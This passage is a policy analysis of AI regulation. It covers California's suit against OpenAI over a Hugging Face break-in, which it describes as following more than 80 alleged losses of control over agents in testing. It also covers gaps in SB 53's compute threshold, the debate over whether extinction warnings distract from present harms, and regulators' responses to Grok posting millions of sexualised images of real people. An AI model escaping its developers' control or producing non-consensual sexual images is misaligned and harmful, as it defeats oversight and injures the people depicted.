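California eventually acted on the break-in using older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to make OpenAI change its practices. The orders matter most because a judge could use them to tell OpenAI how to run its tests, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties.

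California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, or about a third if both figures are right and count the same thing. The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and treats the attack as the foreseeable result of careless testing, but it also quotes OpenAI employees' warning of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Bonta evidently found he could plead both present and future harm in one case.

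OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's executives had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

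### Powerful models below the threshold

Some of the most capable models may not count as frontier models under SB 53, which would be a problem even if the law's definition of an incident were perfect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier.

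Whether they escape the law depends on what Anthropic counted. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the 10^26 threshold, so the law doesn't cover the model. An update that takes another 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law covers the new version even if the update only improved its work with spreadsheets. If the developer had trained a replacement from scratch instead, the count would have started again at zero.

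The text does not mention computing used on a different model to produce training data. A company could therefore train a huge model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and train a smaller public model to imitate it with 3 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the text covers the huge model but not the public one.

A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duties under SB 53. A company that has trained even one is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to models above the threshold. It does not have to publish transparency reports for models below the threshold, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving them. Only the whistleblower rules cover all its general-purpose models. Anthropic may well publish the same information about every Claude model, but for those below the threshold the public would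 be relying on the company's goodwill, as it did before the law.

The gap will probably widen. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that better methods could produce more capable and riskier models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a new model could match one that took 9 × 10^26 operations two years earlier using only 10^26, and SB 53 would not cover it. SB 1047 would have had the same problem. Regulators could have changed its computing threshold from 2027, but not its requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

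Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used. This weakens the main argument for a compute threshold, that a regulator can easily check it, because a regulator can do so only if the developer opens its records.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more small companies. Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but a developer cannot know the results before training. A simpler fix would be to apply the reporting duties to every general-purpose model made by a company that has crossed the threshold once, as the whistleblower chapter already does. This would still miss a developer that had never crossed it.

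California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, would limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

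## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and the tests of it

Since the spring of 2023, critics of extinction warnings have argued that the warnings distract from present harms. Zoe Lofgren repeated the argument in 2024 when she complained that SB 1047 neglected deepfakes in favour of hypothetical dangers. People have asserted or denied this claim much more often than they have tested it. The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), a set of experiments in which extinction headlines did little to reduce ordinary readers' worry about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings distract legislatures or affect budgets, although distraction there would probably do more damage.

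### The 2023 statement and its critics

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three years later. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

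The one-sentence statement mentioned no present harm. However, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel, and the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation among them. The organisers evidently did not intend to push present harms aside. But the distraction claim is about the warnings' effects, whatever the intent, and the statement is much easier to quote than the press release.

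The criticism predates the statement by two months. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and three co-authors published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed those proposals. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

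Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine look responsible for harm when the people who built it are responsible. This objection does not depend on attention being scarce. California's attorney general took much the same view in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and attributed it to careless testing.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thought the danger was immediate, but it doesn't apply to those who expected the danger some years later and wanted to use the time to prepare.

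The journal *Nature* followed in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise its two main complaints. The first was that doomsday talk spurs countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Nature and the machines* replies that the editors failed to consider the consequences of being wrong about extinction. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not answer the complaint about distraction, because a justified warning can still draw attention away from something else.

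The essay by Richards and colleagues gave the fullest account of how extinction warnings might distract from present harms, given that laws, money and attention are limited. They also worried about subjects outside AI, including climate change, migration and nuclear war. But they conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence could usefully draw the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety. If so, the warnings could increase attention to AI as a whole, and present harms might receive some of the increase.

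The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The same week, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI's future. In a second article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

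Coxon does not fit that view well, since he had just left the industry and was attacking it. Hubinger fits it better, and some people took his post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Even Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, credited Coxon with showing outsiders what people at the leading laboratories think.

### Five claims in one

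"Distraction" covers at least five claims, and evidence about one says little about the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention shifts | People worry less about present harms after hearing extinction warnings | Their worry stays the same or rises |
| Money and staff shift | Groups working on present harms lose grants and researchers to work on extinction | Their funding and staff hold up, and work on extinction draws on new money |
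| Legislative time shifts | Bills on present harms stall when catastrophe bills compete with them | Legislatures pass both, or the delays have other causes |
| Companies gain influence over the rules | Extinction arguments lead legislators to adopt what companies propose | Those arguments produce rules that companies oppose |
| Remedies tilt towards secrecy and central control | Rules against catastrophe restrict openness or hide information that others need | The rules produce public information and outside checks |

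Every row requires a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a legislature's committees spend 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. Extinction warnings then bring the total to 150 hours, of which 60 go to catastrophe. That leaves 90 hours for present harms, ten fewer than before, even though total time on AI has grown. If the total had instead risen to 200 hours, with the same 60 on catastrophe, present harms would have gained 40 hours while their share fell from 100% to 70%. A falling share is therefore not enough to show distraction. Distraction is also possible when work on present harms grows, because that work might have grown faster without the warnings.

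Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument a little differently, as attributing four effects to extinction talk: more hype and investment, dominance by executives, corporate framing and futuristic legislation. They find it largely unsupported. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to read the paper with some care, but its arguments can be checked against the record.

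### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the distraction hypothesis in each study, so readers can check that they did not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

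One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ more in content than in tone.

In February, participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, a measure the researchers called capability. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The June study measured capability, likelihood and impact.

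The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate risks | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
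| Capability, February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, because testing 69 hypotheses at that cut-off would produce about three or four significant results by chance, on average, even if none of the effects were real.

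Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one from February is significant after adjustment. The one decrease deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that missed significance by a thousandth. This drop is larger than any of the increases measured on the same scale, and it is what the distraction claim predicts.

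The larger June study did not reproduce that result. Its estimate has a margin of error, calculated from the published figures, of about 0.29 points either way on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with a fall of up to roughly 0.2 points, but not with one of 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of 0.16 points. A small effect on how seriously people take present harms therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than "do not distract".

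Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. These results make it hard to argue that concern about extinction already dominated public opinion by mid-2024.

The experiments did not test the effect of years of coverage, which is what the critics are complaining about. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. By 2024 many people in the control group had presumably seen extinction stories already, so the experiments measure the effect of a few more. The ratings also let participants call everything serious, whereas legislators and newspaper editors have limited time and space and must choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to that choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

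Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, similarly describes the study as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals that leaves open the questions about funding, expertise, regulation and who sets the agenda.

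The uproar over Coxon's post exposed people to extinction warnings much more heavily than five headlines would. Axios notes that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction warnings entered the mainstream. A survey that began before the post appeared and followed the same people through that September could have shown whether those worries faded.

### Money and staff

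The best-known evidence on funding dates from late 2023, when Grunewald, whose analysis Swoboda and colleagues rely on, looked at what had happened to work on present harms since extinction warnings became prominent that spring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how long.

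These figures are evidence against the most alarming version of the claim, in which extinction warnings quickly cut off funding for work on present harms. They are weaker evidence against a slower shift. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of the August decisions may have been under way before the statement appeared. ChatGPT had also made every kind of work on AI easier to fund. Without the extinction warnings, DAIR might have received even more, or it might have received less if the warnings helped persuade foundations that AI mattered.

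Grunewald also examined Google searches as evidence of public attention. Search interest in most present harms, and in the people who campaign about them, held steady or grew. A statistical model associated more searches about existential risk with fewer about copyright and slightly fewer about AI ethics, but with more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The model allowed for growing interest in AI generally but assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepted was probably wrong. The data also cover only a few months of 2023, so they cannot show what has happened since.

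There is less evidence about staff. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that year that technology companies had laid off many members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He explained that such work costs money and investors dislike the expense. The distraction claim predicts such layoffs too, but companies would have had this financial motive even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

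A more recent survey shows that specialists have not all converged on one danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence operations got 22.1% and dangerous AI capabilities 21.6%, a difference of about one person if everyone answered. The survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether experts have moved from one subject to the other. It also measures what concerns experts, which may differ from what they are funded to work on.

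### Legislative time

Some legislators have accepted the distraction claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee's view that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee named cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as more immediate dangers. The article argues that neither side's list reflects the global South very well, and notes that disinformation campaigns there, such as those in Kenya, did damage before large language models existed.

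The nearest thing to an experiment on legislators is Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, which tested how to get their attention. In late 2021 the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, varying the messages at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information, and a control version only described the think tank. The content stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The researchers then counted clicks on further material and webinar registrations.

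In *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) report that stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% over the control message, and expert information raised it by 28%. Legislators responded as well to messages about ethics as to messages about competition, regardless of party.

If stories attract legislators, a vivid story about extinction could attract them too, as critics fear. But a story about one man whom the police wrongly arrested attracted them about as much as a story about rivalry with China, so present harms can evidently compete for legislators' attention when somebody describes them well. The experiment did not include an extinction message. It also could not have detected distraction, because opening one email takes an office almost no time, and the study did not measure what the office neglected as a result.

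Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public attention to AI in general leads policymakers' attention, but that public attention to its ethical side does not. If that still holds, the results from Hoes and Gilardi are less reassuring, because voters could keep worrying about bias and deepfakes while their representatives noticed only the general alarm about AI.

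The legislative record so far offers little support for the distraction claim. California enacted several laws against election deepfakes in 2024 but no law on catastrophic risk until SB 53 a year later. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against intimate deepfakes, in 2025, but by late November 2026 it had passed neither of the bills that would let officials restrict or shut down an advanced model. In Britain, the shutdown clause shared one day's debate with nearly twenty others. These places have enacted more statutes on present harms than on catastrophic risk.

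The number of statutes is a poor measure of how much time legislators spend on an issue, though. A deepfake law can consist of a single new criminal offence, while SB 1047 and SB 53 occupied California's legislators, lobbyists and governor for two years. Critics could reasonably say that this effort might have gone into a stronger privacy law. To test that, researchers would need data on the hours spent on hearings and staff work, and would need to compare states that considered a catastrophe bill with similar states that did not.

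Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same California record and on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which addressed both present harms, such as bias, fraud and job losses, and more extreme risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Policymakers' interest in extinction risk has fallen as well as risen. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that they turned away from it at the Paris AI summit in 2025, and supports the shift because resources are limited. If extinction risk had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention at the summit. It is hard to tell whether they did, because governments had by then also become more interested in economic growth from AI.

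That interest may draw more attention away from present harms than extinction warnings do. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees on AI, found that the reports acknowledge risks but systematically emphasise benefits. A legislator who hears mainly about jobs and investment may neglect deepfakes without ever thinking about superintelligence. Critics of extinction warnings may lose more votes to promises of growth than to the existential-risk camp, their more obvious opponent.

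### Companies' influence over the rules

Calo offered two reasons why AI companies might welcome talk of extinction. Dealing with bias, surveillance and lost jobs would cost them money now, whereas a distant danger requires them to do little. Saying that a product could end the world also tells people that it is powerful. He predicted that action against extinction risk would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories.

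Three years later, his prediction looks partly right. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. But the same fears also led to SB 1047, which included a duty of care and outside audits, and to the AI Kill Switch Act, which included fines of up to $20 million a day. If either had become law, a company that spread fear of extinction to avoid regulation would have made a serious mistake.

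The companies' conduct can be interpreted in more than one way. Meta fought SB 1047, but this was not inconsistent, because its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. OpenAI's conduct is stronger evidence for the critics, because its chief executive signed the warning and its executives then opposed the bill meant to act on it. A critic could say that OpenAI did just what Calo described, endorsing the fear in general while resisting any particular rule. But OpenAI did not get its influence from the warning alone. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives have long dominated policy in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down.

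Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more specific case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of large technology companies. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested limiting the danger from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

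Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now cite an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify their own thresholds. They say these groups also borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while loosening what those terms require. As a result, in their view, armed forces may adopt AI systems that would fail traditional safety engineering standards. This goes further than the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because it implies that such warnings could make some catastrophes more likely.

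SB 53 supports part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, since it lets each company decide how much risk its own framework tolerates. Their argument is weaker where it links lower standards to fear of extinction. Fear of losing a race with China is a reason to build AI faster, while fear of extinction is usually a reason to slow down. Khlaaf and Myers West treat the two fears together, which makes it hard to tell how much either contributes. A government that wanted fast military adoption could lower its standards because of the race alone. Their remedy, having public institutions set the thresholds, would be useful whichever fear is to blame, and many people worried about extinction would want it too.

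Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, poorly supported claims and little about the infrastructure, politics and corporate power on which AI depends. They give several examples of extinction warnings reaching governments. The president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the Center helped to draft SB 1047. These examples show influence on policy, but mostly by a non-profit group and academic researchers. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is less convincing because he is one of the best-known opponents of slowing AI down.

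### Secrecy and central control

The last claim has the clearest examples. The American government cited no public evidence in its order against two Anthropic models, and it has not published its framework for reviewing new models. Critics of both fear that a few companies and agencies will control access to AI. But officials justified the order by pointing to hacking and foreign intelligence. Blaming extinction warnings would require showing that they made such powers easier to accept, which is plausible but so far unproven. SB 53 is a closer test because legislators wrote it with catastrophic risk in mind. Its results are mixed, since large developers' safety frameworks are now public but their incident reports are not.

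Supporters of both causes reply that much of the same oversight could serve both. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, argued in August 2023 that tackling AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. A joint letter from the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, called for licensing AI to deal with present harms and emerging threats together. Gebru and colleagues demanded that companies document their training data and the design of their models, and that documentation would also help someone looking for dangerous capabilities. An auditor who checks whether a company tested its model for help with biological weapons could check in the same visit whether the model makes sexual images of real people.

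However, the law has to require companies to address both catastrophic risks and present harms. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe leaves out sexual deepfakes, so a company's framework can satisfy the law without mentioning them. Legislators could add them with modest effort, since the companies, the regulator and the paperwork are already in place. If legislators repeatedly chose not to because the statute was "about" catastrophe, that would be better evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms than most of what critics have offered.

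Some measures would still help with present harms or existential risk, but not both. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data is a priority on some views of present harm and useless on some views of existential risk. Money and time spent on that work can't be spent on reducing existential risk.

Campaigners against deepfakes have their own reason to want limits on what developers release, and may side with people who fear extinction. Somebody who wants to make sexual images of a classmate can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and no company can then refuse the request. Open-weight models are still often given as the main conflict between preventing extinction and addressing present harms, because restricting them may prevent catastrophic misuse while making it harder for outsiders to study AI or compete with large companies.

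## Grok's sexualised images and the powers regulators already had

From late December 2025, sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spread across the social network X. Users did not have to download an open-weight model to make them, because Grok has a public account on X. A user could ask it to undress the woman in a photograph or put her in a bikini, and the account would post the result where anyone could see it. Users did the same with photographs of children. British and European regulators could investigate X under existing laws, and they began within weeks. The British regulator was still gathering evidence in October 2026, and the European Commission had yet to reach a decision in early December.

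### How many images

X introduced the image-editing feature on 29 December, and two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

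The best-known estimate of the abuse is that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's figures. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and it then scaled up to all the images Grok had made, about 4.62 million:

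12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

The arithmetic is correct, and the sample is large enough that the total has a margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children and scaled that up to 23,338, but with so few cases the true number could easily be between 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claim is too strong because 23,000 is near the middle of the range and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

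The definition of "sexualised" creates a bigger uncertainty. The group counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It counted these images regardless of whether the person was real or had consented, so a picture like Musk's of himself in a bikini would count. Three million is a reasonable estimate of sexualised images, but the number of non-consensual ones must be lower, and nobody has established by how much.

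Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's total included almost two million images of women. If so, the two figures for women are similar, and most of the difference between the headline totals comes from whom each investigation counted.

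Two smaller studies also found abuse on a very large scale. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, examined images mostly from before the peak. *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports a one-day count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
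| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

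Researchers could produce these figures within weeks because Grok posted the images publicly. They had no comparable way to count images that people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

### Two weeks of restrictions and months of investigation

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published on 3 January, quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. The chatbot writes the account's posts, so the post was weak evidence of what the company was doing. The British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) said in a 3 February update that it had contacted X on 5 January to ask how the images had spread on such a scale.

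X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January (9 January by some accounts). This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in pictures and that Grok's website still made such pictures for free. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that regulators were unimpressed. The European Commission called the images illegal and asked X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026.

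Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X said it would stop everyone, including paying users, from using Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". All three Asian countries had restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards.

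These measures worked fairly well on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the images in its first sample but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Grok still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its app and website could still produce far more explicit images than its account on X. It is hard to tell which government prompted the changes. X had already limited the feature to paying users before any country blocked Grok or Ofcom opened its investigation, so threats and bad publicity may have been enough to bring about that step. The wider restriction came after both the first blocks and the start of the investigation.

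The formal inquiries have been much slower. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), such a case normally moves from requests for information to an investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A company can also settle by making binding commitments.

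The Commission seems to have a strong case. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and the Act requires platforms to assess both, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. She wrote on 3 December that the outcome of the case would affect whether the Act could deal with more contested harms, such as disinformation.

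In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating on 3 February how X and xAI had used people's personal data. Ofcom has narrowed its separate investigation. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that some pornography on X had been visible to accounts that had not passed an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It is now concentrating on X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step at which it sets out its evidence and the company may reply. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

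### What the Online Safety Act leaves out

In its February update, Ofcom also explained why it could investigate X over these images but not xAI's separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time may be none of these.

| What happens | What the Act requires |
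|---|---|
| Grok's account posts a sexual image of a real woman on X | X must assess the risk, take proportionate measures to stop users encountering illegal images, and remove them quickly |
| A user makes the image privately in a standalone chatbot that neither searches the internet nor lets users share content | Nothing, unless the image is pornographic |
| The private image is pornographic | The service must use age checks to keep children from seeing it |
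| The user later uploads the image to X | X's duties apply from then on |

The age check prevents a 15-year-old from seeing the image, but it doesn't protect the woman pictured, because an adult can still make it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. X's restrictions in January had not stopped that service from making them.

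The government knew that chatbots were a problem before the scandal. On 3 December 2025, almost four weeks before X introduced the editing feature, the technology secretary told MPs that the government would look at how to regulate them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* later gave ministers a power to close the gap. In December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use that power, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would require more chatbot providers to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content, and would let Ofcom fine those that did not. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027 and regulations are due to follow that year, so the gap will have lasted at least a year after Ofcom described it.

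### Offences for users and toolmakers

British criminal law also had a gap when users flooded X with intimate deepfakes. Sharing one without consent was illegal, but creating one of an adult was not. Parliament had passed an offence of creating such images in 2025, but it took effect only on 6 February 2026, about three weeks after X had stopped most of them. *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation*, by the law firm Olliers, says that the uproar added urgency. The offence covers making or requesting these images, and still applies to anyone who makes them privately.

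Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June, adds a second offence of making, adapting or supplying something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers programs, electronic information and online services. Company directors can also be guilty if they consented to the crime or connived in it.

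The offence clearly covers an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. Grok is a harder case because it is a general-purpose chatbot and most of its uses have nothing to do with nudity. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company supplied it for making intimate images. Prosecutors would have struggled to show this on the day the editing feature appeared, but their case would have been much stronger after a week in which the company could see how people were using the feature and left it running. The offence cannot apply to what happened in January, but it could apply if something similar happened again.

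The company could defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This seems a sensible way to treat general-purpose tools. A developer with good filters could have a defence even if somebody found a jailbreak. Charging for the feature would hardly count as a reasonable step.

Because the offence covers electronic information, it could also apply to someone who modifies an open-weight model to undress people and publishes the modified model. Foreign suppliers are harder to reach. The section expressly covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but a court might have to decide whether an American company that serves a user in London is acting in England. The Home Office's police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared in October,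 more than three months after the offence took effect.

### Blocking an AI service

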